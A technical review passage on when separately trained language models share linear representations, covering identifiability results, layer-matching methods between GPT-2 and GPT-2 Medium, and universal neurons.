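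*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) identifies which linear properties carry over in this way. For example, a probe on the final vector of a text might predict whether the model would answer "yes" or "no" if the question "Is the text written in English?" came next. Under the paper's conditions, either every model with the same predictions has this property or none does. This result doesn't explain why any model should have the property.

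### Different widths and unequal predictions

GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium break two of the four premises. Their widths differ, and Medium is better at predicting text.

The first problem partly causes the second. Choose any reference token $y_0$ and imagine a table with a row for every context and a column for every token, where each entry is

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot (g(y) - g(y_0))$$

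The rank of this table, the number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed the model's width. Marconato and colleagues call this rank the model's effective complexity. It depends only on the predictions, so two models that make the same predictions have the same effective complexity, even if their widths differ. A linear map then still connects the parts of their final vectors that affect the predictions, while the other parts can differ arbitrarily. GPT-2's table has a rank of at most 768. If GPT-2 Medium uses all its 1,024 dimensions, its table has a rank of 1,024, and the two models can't make identical predictions, however long GPT-2 is trained.

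Perhaps it is enough if the predictions are close. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that this depends on how one measures closeness. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over contexts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, p') = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)}$$

Language models learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which differs from the KL divergence between the text and the model only by a constant. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models with unrelated representations and an arbitrarily small KL divergence between them. In the first model, every token's vector $g(y)$ has the same length $\rho$, and each context's vector $f(x)$ lies closest to the vector of one token. The second model reassigns the same vectors among the tokens, and each context's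 vector moves with its token's. Both models then give the same token the highest probability in every context, although for a suitable reassignment no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. As $\rho$ grows, that probability approaches 1 in both models and the divergence approaches zero, while the context vectors do not change. In a simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, and the average canonical correlation between the two models' representations never rose above 0.001.

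This is possible because the theorem's proof uses the log ratios of all tokens, however improbable, whereas KL divergence weights each token by its probability. If one model assigns a token a probability of one in a million and the other assigns it one in a billion, the log ratio differs by about 7, but this adds almost nothing to the divergence. In most contexts nearly all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are implausible, so many log ratios can differ in this way.

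Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar representations in real networks. They trained an image classifier with a two-coordinate final representation twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation was only 0.55. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. The divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small, so the example shows that equally good models can have dissimilar representations, but not that models with nearly equal predictions can.

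A stricter measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that if the logits of two models differ little on average, a linear map approximately connects their final vectors. A small KL divergence also limits the difference in logits, but only very loosely. The squared difference can be as large as the divergence multiplied by

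$$\frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a lower bound on the probability that either model gives any token. With GPT-2's vocabulary $\tau$ is at most 1/50,257, which makes this factor more than 23 million.

The difference between the two measures also matters in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. When the team distilled image classifiers, students trained to minimise KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could recover from the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved these concepts better. The training of GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium controlled only KL divergence, the weaker measure.

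Real networks are more alike than these guarantees require, and the similarity tends to grow with size. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of self-supervised image models and varied the number of hidden units from 64 to 8,192. The final representations in each pair came closer to being linearly related as the models got larger or were trained on more data. Nielsen and colleagues also found that wider networks were more similar on a synthetic task. The theorem alone can't explain this, so training probably favours some representations over others that would predict equally well.

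### Middle layers

Researchers usually look for concept directions in the middle of a model, where the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem relies on the dot product between $f(x)$ and the token vectors, but several nonlinear layers lie between a middle activation and the logits. A network could distort its middle representation with any invertible nonlinear function, reverse the distortion in a later layer, and make the same predictions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes extending the theorem to middle layers as an open problem. This gap matters because linear concepts often emerge in these layers and can weaken before the output.

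Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, have since proved a partial result. Take two trained copies of a network whose optimal outputs are unique. Their middle representations then agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

$$\varepsilon = c\,\Delta\,\sqrt{2L + L^2}$$

Here $c$ and $\Delta$ are constants that don't depend on the model, and $1 + L$ limits how strongly the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. If the later layers preserve distances, $L$ is zero and the match is exact. However, the square root rises steeply from there, to 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for 10%.

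Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to test. A language model probably doesn't come close to meeting it, since its later layers have to represent very different texts similarly when they call for the same next word. The result also assumes equal widths. Roeder and colleagues' comparison of the four GPT-2 models fits this picture, as they found the last layers more linearly related than three earlier ones.

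### A universal stock of features

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, start from features instead of predictions. They propose that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, there is a layer in each between which an affine map exists:

$$h_T(x) \approx A\,h_S(x) + p$$

Here $S$ stands for the source model and $T$ for the target. The argument for this hypothesis has three premises:

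1. There is a universal set of features, which are directions in a space with more dimensions than either model has. On a text $x$, adding up the active features, each multiplied by its strength, gives a vector $z(x)$ in this space.
2. Each model stores a linear compression of that space, so that $h_S = P_S^\top z + b_S$ and $h_T = P_T^\top z + b_T$.
3. At the chosen layers, both models activate the same features with the same strengths, so $z(x)$ is the same in both equations.

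To get from $h_S$ to $h_T$, one undoes the source's compression and applies the target's:

$$A = P_T^\top (P_S^\top)^{+}, \qquad p = b_T - A\,b_S$$

The symbol $+$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that doesn't have one.

The premises are not enough for the conclusion. Substituting $h_S$ into the map gives

$$A\,h_S + p = P_T^\top\, \Pi\, z + b_T, \qquad \Pi = (P_S^\top)^{+} P_S^\top$$

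The correct target activation has $z$ where this has $\Pi z$. The matrix $\Pi$ is a projection. It keeps the part of $z$ that the source model stored and sets the rest to zero, because the pseudo-inverse can't recover what the source's compression threw away. The error is therefore

$$P_T^\top (I - \Pi)\, z$$

If $z$ can vary freely, this is always zero only when the target uses nothing that the source dropped. That is possible when going from a large model to a small one, but impossible from GPT-2 to the wider GPT-2 Medium if Medium uses its full width. Yet Bello and colleagues mainly want to transfer directions from small models to large ones. They hypothesize only an approximate equality, though, which can still hold if the dropped features are weak, rare, or easy to predict from the others.

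Even when the whole activation doesn't transfer, a particular concept might. Suppose the target stores sentiment and subject separately, as $(s, t)$, and the source has only one coordinate. If the source stores $s$, the map gives $(s, 0)$ and sentiment arrives intact. If the source squeezes both concepts into its one coordinate as $s + t$, the map becomes

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 \\ 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

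Raising sentiment by one unit in the source then raises both sentiment and subject by half a unit in the target. A small model that stores many features in superposition could transfer such mixed directions.

The third premise is the weakest because it assumes most of what the argument should explain. If two layers have the same features at the same strengths, a good linear fit between them is hardly surprising. Bello and colleagues justify the premise by noting that the models learn from the same statistical patterns. But a larger model may also learn features that a smaller one lacks. The two may also compute the same feature at different depths, which is why the team paired layers at similar relative depths.

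They also looked for common features directly, using SAEs with 16,384 features each for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They fitted a matrix that predicts the 2B model's feature directions from those of the 9B model. The total error (the square root of the sum of all squared errors) was about 114. Random matrices of the same dimensions gave a much larger error, and the team took this as strong evidence that the two sets of directions are related almost linearly.

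The result is much weaker than it looks. SAE feature directions usually have length one. If these do, the 2B dictionary has a total length of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$ on the same scale as the error, and the fit missed 79% of its squared length. A regression with 3,584 columns to fit 16,384 rows would account for 22% of the squared length by chance, leaving an error of about 113, so unrelated directions would have given almost the same result. The random matrices may have done worse only because their entries were larger.

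The test could also fail even if the features were shared, because it pairs features by their position in each dictionary, and separately trained SAEs list their features in arbitrary order. The steering tests in which Bello and colleagues carried vectors from the 2B model to the 9B model are better evidence for their hypothesis.

### Convergence on a model of the world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, objectives and types of input differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as models see only texts and images. Among 78 vision models, the paper found that those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations more like those of vision models,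 as measured by which items were close together in each.

The paper suggests three causes, all hypotheses that it did not test separately. The first is task pressure. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that suit all of them, and predicting the next word of any text on the web amounts to a great many tasks. The second is capacity. If there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it and to find it. Larger models could also fit the data in more complicated ways, but the third cause is a bias of deep networks towards simple solutions, which supposedly strengthens with size. If capacity and simplicity matter in the GPT-2 family, GPT-2 Large and XL should resemble each other more than GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium do.

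It also gives a mathematical argument for an idealised world. This world is a sequence of events, and every kind of observation, such as a picture or a sentence, corresponds one-to-one to the events. A model learns a vector for each observation by distinguishing pairs that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, the dot products approach

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

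where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together. Because the correspondence is one-to-one, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences. A vision model and a language model therefore end up with the same dot products up to a constant, and hence with the same distances between items. A rotation and a shift would then turn one representation into the other, which is the strictest form of shared geometry.

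The one-to-one correspondence is the weakest premise, as the paper acknowledges. A photograph can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description fully conveys a solar eclipse. Measured agreement between language and vision models was also modest, at most 0.16 out of 1. More detailed captions increased it, as expected if missing information were part of the problem. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* reports that agreement is more robust on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

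GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium avoid the problem of missing information because they learned from the same text, but this also makes them a poor test of the hypothesis. If two models capture how often things occur together in the same text, the formula above gives them the same dot products, even if the text doesn't describe a real world. Shared directions in these two models are therefore consistent with convergence on reality but could arise without it. GPT-2 also learns by predicting the next token, not by comparing pairs, so the derivation applies to it only by analogy.

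### Shared text as a simpler cause

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether shared training data makes models' representations more similar. For language, they split a corpus, either Shakespeare or a collection of simple children's stories, into 80 blocks. They then trained pairs of nanoGPT models, which are small GPT-style transformers, on sets of blocks that ranged from no overlap to complete overlap. The more the sets overlapped, the higher the models' CKA, both on held-out text from the same corpus and on Wikipedia text.

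In another series of experiments, the team trained each model on up to three corpora, such as stories, computer code and textbooks, and varied how many corpora the two models shared. Similarity generally rose with the number of shared corpora. Models that shared more corpora shared both more text and more kinds of text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

To separate the effect of data from that of task, the team trained pairs of classifiers on the same images, each showing a coloured shape and a digit, and varied how much their tasks overlapped. At one extreme, one classifier named the shape and the other named the digit. At the opposite extreme, both named the shape, the digit and the colour. The classifiers became more similar as their tasks did, even though the images stayed the same. So shared data isn't the only cause of the similarity, and the experiment gives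 some support to the idea that task pressure contributes.

Li and colleagues also measured how closely similarity followed overlap, using mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both increased together. These numbers don't show that tasks matter more than data, because the figure for tasks comes from a single image dataset and one type of network. Contrary to the general trend, on two of the image datasets, classifiers tested on familiar kinds of images were more alike when they had fewer classes in common. All the models were small, and the team compared only models with the same architecture.

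GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium both learned to predict the next token of the same corpus, WebText. They also have the same layout of layers, which could make them similar before any training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics, not to a common model of reality. By contrast, *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) found almost no similarity between untrained models. It used a different measure, based on the movements between representations, so the apparent contribution of architecture depends partly on the measure.

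Models trained on different kinds of data provide a better test of whether anything besides shared text makes models agree. Vision and language models have few training examples in common, so direct overlap can't easily explain their agreement. But people produced both the pictures and the text on the web, often about the same subjects, and large models almost inevitably share some sources. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* therefore leaves open how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world.

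## Matching layers between models of different depth

A researcher has to decide which layers to connect before fitting a map from GPT-2 to GPT-2 Medium. Medium has twice as many layers, so a one-to-one pairing leaves at least half of them unmatched. The choice matters because the reading along a concept direction changes between layers, as it does for "fail" in "You never fail". Each way of pairing layers also assumes something about how a deeper model uses its extra layers.

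### Four ways to pair layers

The simplest rule pairs layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 6 of GPT-2 and layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium. This makes sense if the deeper model performs the same steps as the shallower one but spreads them evenly over more layers.

Another rule counts backwards from the output. If models A and B have $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers, then layer $\ell_A$ of A goes with layer

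$$\ell_B = \ell_A + (L_B - L_A)$$

Counting layers back from the output pairs layer 6 of GPT-2 with layer 18 of GPT-2 Medium and leaves Medium's first 12 layers without partners. The reasoning is that both models have to end by turning a vector into a prediction, so their last layers should do similar work. This method would suit a deeper model that does its extra work in its first layers. If the extra work came last, it would be better to count from the input, which pairs layer 6 with layer 6.

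A third approach is to measure the similarity between one layer of A and every layer of B, then take the layer of B with the highest score. Chen and colleagues did this with SVCCA on a small sample of tokens, after choosing the layer of the smaller model arbitrarily:

| Models (number of layers) | Layer in the smaller model | Same relative depth in the larger | Layer with the highest SVCCA score |
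|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m (6) and Pythia-160m (12) | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-2 (12) and GPT-2 Medium (24) | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B (26) and Gemma-2-9B (42) | 20 | 32.3 | 33 |

For the Gemma models, the search results matched relative depth. In the two pairs where the depth doubles, the search picked an earlier layer than relative depth would suggest. Layer 10 of Medium has a relative depth of 0.42, compared with 0.5 for layer 6 of GPT-2. This difference may not matter much, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and nearby layers tend to have similar activations. Chen and colleagues left the question of how the layer choice affects their results to future work. Even quite distant layers can sometimes be stitched together, so a working map doesn't prove that the layers are the right pair.

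The fourth approach reconstructs each layer of the target model from a weighted mixture of the source model's layers, rather than matching it to a single layer. It learns a weight for every combination of layers.

### Nearest neighbours in 24 models

The broadest evidence for relative depth comes from the geometry of activations. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared every layer of 24 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, the developer of Falcon.

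They ran each model on the same 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, an open re-creation of GPT-2's training data, and recorded the activation at the last token after every layer. They then compared every layer of one model with every layer of another, scoring each pair by mutual nearest neighbours, with 10 neighbours for each text and cosine distance. For models with $n_1$ and $n_2$ layers, the scores form an $n_1 \times n_2$ table, which they call an affinity matrix. Random lists of neighbours would score about 0.005.

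One of Wolfram and Schein's texts was an article about training for ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared 7 of its 10 nearest neighbours. These texts had little to do with climbing, but many of them ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared 6 of 10, and Wolfram and Schein found no obvious feature that connected them. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. Obvious similarity between texts therefore doesn't fully explain the overlap between the two models, because it should have produced overlap between Llama's own layers too.

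The affinity matrices showed the same pattern more generally, with high scores along the diagonal, from the first layers of both models to the last, and lower scores on either side. For each layer of one model, the most similar layer of the other was always near the same relative depth. This held even for Falcon Mamba, which replaces attention with a different mechanism.

To test the pattern, Wolfram and Schein compared average scores and found them higher near the diagonal than elsewhere for every pair of models. A t-test gave p-values of at most $8 \times 10^{-7}$, but it treats the cells of the matrix as independent, and neighbouring layers of the same model clearly aren't. They therefore also used a block bootstrap, which cuts the matrix into overlapping 5 by 5 blocks and assembles random blocks into a new matrix. This keeps the similarity between neighbouring cells but destroys any large-scale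 pattern. They did this 100,000 times for each pair and counted how often the new matrix had as large a difference as the real one. The highest p-value for any pair was 0.005 with 5 by 5 blocks and 0.015 with 10 by 10 blocks.

The test shows that the order of the layers corresponds, but it can't decide between the pairing rules. For a matrix that isn't square, Wolfram and Schein define the diagonal as a broad band. If the deeper model has $n$ layers and the shallower one $m$, layer $j$ of the shallower model goes with every layer $i$ for which

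$$j \le i \le j + n - m$$

For GPT-2 and Medium, the band for layer 6 would run from layer 6 to layer 18. A band that wide would include the partners from all the fixed rules above and more than half the cells in the matrix. The evidence for relative depth in particular is the position of the most similar layers, which fits only approximately. In the ice-climbing example, layer 10 of Llama (relative depth 0.31) pairs with layer 20 of Gemma (0.48), but an exact match would have been layer 13 of Gemma.

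The correspondence was also uneven when the models differed greatly in depth. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers) corresponded almost one to one, but many middle layers of Llama matched only a few in Mistral. The late layers all resembled each other, so it was less clear which ones matched. Wolfram and Schein suggest that parsing the input takes about the same number of layers in every model, while the more abstract processing in the middle can take more or fewer. If GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium follow this pattern, the best match for GPT-2's layer 6 should be between layers 6 and 12 of Medium, where Chen and colleagues found it.

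The diagonal also depends on the texts. It appeared for film reviews as well as general web text, and more weakly when one model was given English passages and the other their German translations. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of 100 characters, the models still had many neighbours in common, but the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers of both models grouped the strings by their last few characters, while the neighbours differed between the middle layers of different models. Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version matched along the whole diagonal on web text, but their late layers differed on prompts designed to test instruction following.

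### Learning the layer map

If a layer in one model corresponds to several in another, matching it to only one of them loses information. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) introduced MATCHA, a method that learns which layers to combine. It uses the source model's activations at the last token of a prompt, from all layers at once, to predict the target model's activations at all of its layers.

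Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each source layer. MATCHA first computes a table of weights with one row for each target layer and one column for each source layer:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(X W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The matrix $Q$ contains a learned vector of length $d$ for each target layer, and $XW_K$ contains a vector for each source layer, computed from that layer's activation on the current prompt. The softmax turns each row of dot products into weights for the source layers, much as attention computes weights for tokens. With GPT-2 as the source and GPT-2 Medium as the target, $\alpha$ would have 24 rows and 12 columns. If the row for Medium's layer 12 had a weight of 1 in column 6 and 0 elsewhere, MATCHA would pair that layer with GPT-2's layer 6, as matching by relative depth does.

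The weights then mix the source layers, and a feature map carries the mixtures into the target's space:

$$Z = \alpha X W, \qquad \hat{Y} = Z + \mathrm{FF}(Z)$$

MATCHA uses the same matrix $W$ and small feed-forward network $\mathrm{FF}$ for every layer. Because $\mathrm{FF}$ is nonlinear, a good prediction from MATCHA is weaker evidence of shared directions than an equally good one from an affine map.

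Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA on seven instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in both directions for every pair, which makes 42 maps. They used only about 1,000 prompts for training and validation, and 300 others for testing. One of their measures, recall, asks whether the true activation closest to a predicted one comes from the same prompt:

| Direction of the map | Relative depth | Counting from the output | MATCHA |
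|---|---|---|---|
| Between models of equal depth | 0.727 | 0.716 | 0.833 |
| From deeper to shallower | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.847 |
| From shallower to deeper | 0.686 | not applicable | 0.808 |

The team calls the second and third groups "bigger to smaller" and "smaller to bigger", but measures size by number of layers. Qwen2.5-3B, with 36 layers, therefore counts as bigger than Llama-3.1-8B, with 32.

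All three methods used the same kind of feature map, so the differences come from how they matched the layers. MATCHA did best throughout, and its advantage was largest when the target was deeper. But it also gained 0.106 between models of equal depth, where every layer has a partner, so a difference in depth can't be the only reason to combine layers.

The table is less useful for comparing the two fixed rules. For models of equal depth the rules are identical, yet their scores differ by 0.011, which must come from training and tuning. The difference in the second row is only 0.002, so it counts as a tie. Relative depth did score higher than counting from the output, 0.918 against 0.874, on a reverse search, which looks for the prediction closest to the true activation.

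The feature map mattered at least as much as the pairing rule. An earlier method, Command-V, also pairs layers by relative depth but fits a separate linear regression for every pair. Its recall between models of equal depth was only 0.541, probably because each regression had about 1,000 examples for activations with more than 1,000 coordinates, whereas a shared feature map learns from all layers together.

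Sudakov and colleagues also tried fixed weights based on CKA, which gave a recall of 0.54 to 0.63. This isn't necessarily evidence against choosing the most similar layer, because the weighting may have been close to an average over all layers. CKA lies between 0 and 1, so if the team applied the softmax directly to the scores, the largest weight could be at most about 2.7 times the smallest.

MATCHA's learned weights mostly linked layers at similar relative depths, but each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers. When the models differed in depth, the links often shifted away from equal relative depth in the middle of the network. The correspondence was less clear for pairs that included Gemma.

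When the team kept only the strongest source layer for each target layer, performance dropped substantially, and they concluded that the correspondence involves several layers. But they seem to have removed the other layers after training, when the feature map had already adapted to mixtures of layers, so some loss was inevitable.

Another of their tests suggests that MATCHA's success comes instead from letting the layer weights change with the prompt. They trained two versions that also combined several layers but used the same weights for every prompt. They measured how well each method preserved a prompt's five nearest neighbours by dividing the number of neighbours common to both lists by the number appearing in either. The fixed mixtures scored 0.37 and 0.34, full MATCHA scored 0.42, and relative depth averaged about 0.39 over the 42 maps. Combining layers therefore improved on a single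 partner only when the weights could change with the prompt. A fixed mixture could in principle learn to imitate relative depth, so part of its poor score may reflect difficulties in training.

The team also tested whether a better layer map helps a probe. They trained probes on one model to recognise when it was answering a trivia question wrongly, and kept the one from the best layer. They then mapped a second model's activations into the first model's space and applied the probe there. When the second model was shallower, the probe ranked a right and a wrong answer correctly 69% of the time with MATCHA and 66% with relative depth, where 50% is chance. When it was deeper, the figures were 65.8% and 65.4%. MATCHA reconstructed the activations much better than relative depth did, but improved the probe only slightly.

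### Exceptions to the diagonal

Wolfram and Schein found that models resembled each other about equally at every depth. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) found that the similarity between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B varied with depth. For each pair of layers, they matched the two models' sparse autoencoder features by how strongly their activations correlated, then applied SVCCA to the weights of the matched features. The highest score was 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger. Early layers scored around 0.35, and the last layer tested in the 9B model averaged 0.37. Features paired at random scored below 0.04, so the early and late layers were still somewhat similar.

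The best pair is again near the same relative depth but not exactly at it, since layer 14 of the 2B model would correspond to layer 23 of the 9B model. A more important difference from Wolfram and Schein's results is that the middle layers were much more alike than the others. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Wolfram and Schein compared neighbour lists, which depend on how a layer arranges whole texts, while Son and colleagues compared the arrangement of the features themselves. Claims that two models are most alike in the middle need to specify the measure, since Son and colleagues' own results also changed with it. The average correlation between matched features was highest at the ends of the two models, including between layer 22 of the smaller and layer 39 of the larger.

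The position of particular concepts can differ much more than the general pattern suggests. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) examined how two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, represent 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops and imports. For each construct, Wilam wrote some prompts that used it and others that contained its keyword somewhere irrelevant, such as in a comment. Wilam then counted the neurons in each layer that were active whenever the construct was present but not when only its keyword appeared.

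Largely the same constructs had many neurons of their own in Qwen and DeepSeek, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But these neurons made up the largest share of active neurons at layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen (a relative depth of 0.6 to 0.7) and at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek (about 0.2). Each model's range was the same for both programming languages, so the position seems to depend on the model and not on the language.

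Relative depth would be a poor guide to finding these constructs in a second model, but there are reasons to be cautious about the gap. Wilam used the same threshold for every layer of both models, counting a neuron as active if its output exceeded 0.5. If the typical size of the outputs grows differently with depth in the two models, a fixed threshold could shift the peak. The information also exists outside the peak, since probes in Qwen could distinguish a Python construct from its bare keyword with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer. Only the Qwen result has causal support. Removing the neurons for import, try, while and assert at layers 18 to 21 disrupted predictions that relied on the construct more than those that relied on the keyword, and more than removing random neurons did.

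Code constructs are a small part of what a layer represents, so they could peak at different depths even if the overall geometry matched best between layers at the same relative depth. For the same reason, the layer with the highest similarity score on general text may not be the best one for sentiment. Someone transferring a sentiment direction would do better to test several target layers on sentiment itself, using one set of texts to choose the layer and another to evaluate the transfer.

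### What the extra layers do

A deeper model could use its extra layers to take the same steps more gradually, or to build on the results with steps for which a shallower model has no room. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied the division of labour between layers in all four GPT-2 models, along with models from the Pythia and Phi families. They proposed that every model goes through four stages:

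1. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. The next layers build up features of the text, with little progress towards a prediction.
3. From about the halfway point, the model turns these features into candidates for the next token.
4. The last layers sharpen the prediction by suppressing unsuitable candidates.

Several measurements support this division. Attention to the previous five tokens was strongest in early layers. Lad and colleagues also tracked when a prediction forms using the logit lens, which reads a prediction from each layer by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream there. Predictions read this way stayed far from the final one until about halfway through the model. The measurements followed similar curves in models of different depth when plotted by relative depth, which suggests that GPT-2 Medium uses more layers for each stage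 than GPT-2. Lad and colleagues caution that the stages overlap and that some kinds of token may follow different paths.

They also deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones. Removing the first layer ruined the predictions, but removing one of the others usually left the models with 72 to 95% of their accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, so the exact order of the middle layers isn't critical. Deeper models were more robust, which fits the idea that each of their layers takes a smaller step, but could also mean that some layers are redundant. GPT-2 may be unusually robust because it was trained with dropout, which encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the network.

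Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested the two possibilities more directly with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B, which have 28 and 48 layers. They fitted a linear map from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger, 1,344 maps in total, and measured the error relative to the length of the true activation:

$$\frac{\|h_{14\mathrm{B}}^{\ell} - f_{\ell m}(h_{1.5\mathrm{B}}^{m})\|}{\|h_{14\mathrm{B}}^{\ell}\|}$$

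Here $f_{\ell m}$ is the map from layer $m$ of the small model to layer $\ell$ of the large one. Csordás and colleagues found that the errors were lowest along the diagonal, where the two layers are at equal relative depth. They concluded that the larger model is more like a stretched version of the smaller one. They reasoned that if the 14B model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the number of its layers that the small model could predict well should be only about the number of layers in the small model, and the rest should fit badly.

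The diagonal supports this only for the part of the activations that the maps can predict. The smaller model's activations have 1,536 dimensions and the 14B model's have 5,120, so each map's output covers less than a third of the target's dimensions. The 14B model could perform new computations in the rest while the predictable part still followed the diagonal.

Csordás and colleagues also looked for signs that a model uses more of its depth on harder problems. In Llama-3.1-70B, they skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on later layers. Skipping a layer in the second half still affected the prediction for the current token, but it hardly changed the computations for later tokens. The second half therefore seems to refine the next prediction more than it produces intermediate results for later use. They then summarised how deep the useful computation went by averaging the layer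 numbers, with each layer weighted by its effect $e_\ell$ on later computation:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

If the model solved problems by building each step on the last, this score should rise with the number of steps. It didn't rise with harder mathematics problems or with questions that required chaining more facts. The samples were small, with 20 examples at each difficulty level.

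Csordás and colleagues nevertheless found that, among 132 base models, deeper ones scored higher on benchmarks, even after controlling for other aspects of size. They also trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems and found that later steps of a calculation used deeper layers, although they examined only four examples in detail. A transformer can therefore learn to build one step on another across its layers, even though the larger pretrained models showed little sign of it.

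## GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium compared

GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium are about as easy a test of shared directions as two separately trained models of different sizes can be. They split text into the same tokens, were trained on the same web pages and have the same layout of layers. Medium is deeper and wider, with 16 attention heads per layer instead of 12 and 4,096 feed-forward neurons per layer instead of 3,072. If a method for transferring directions between models fails on this pair, it will probably fail on models with less in common. Success is less informative, since it may depend on the shared tokenizer or training text.

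### Universal neurons: a baseline at equal size

Models of different sizes are unlikely to be more alike than models of the same size, so a useful baseline is how similar two GPT-2 models are when only their random starting weights differ. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured this neuron by neuron in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They used five replicas of GPT-2 and five of GPT-2 Medium, which an earlier project had trained on OpenWebText from different random weights.

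A neuron here is one coordinate of the long vector between the two matrices of a feed-forward block. For each neuron in one replica, the team searched every other replica for the neuron whose activity correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, so such a search will always find something. As a control, they repeated it after mixing the neurons of each layer with a random matrix, which keeps the layer's information but destroys the individual neurons. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

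$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Bigl(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}\Bigr)$$

where $M$ is the set of the other four replicas, $\rho_{ij}^m$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of replica $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}$ is the correlation with the $j$th random mixture. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and acknowledged that no principle dictates this threshold.

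By this standard, 4.16% of the neurons in GPT-2 small were universal, compared with 1.23% in GPT-2 Medium. The team suggested that larger models might have fewer universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because only 1.26% of neurons were universal in Pythia-160m, which has the same depth and width as GPT-2 small.

Most universal neurons are easy to interpret. Many respond to a single word or fragment, and others to the token after a comma, position in the text, a grammatical feature such as negation, or a topic such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters, GPT-2 Medium had a universal neuron that responded to the letter and, less strongly, to tokens beginning with it. A neuron's best match in the other replica tended to be at the same depth.

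In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed the five GPT-2 small replicas through training. Universal neurons made up 4.74% of all neurons a quarter of the way through, 5.56% at the halfway point and 5.71% at three quarters. Most of the agreement had therefore developed before the first measurement. More than 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. The middle layers changed the most.

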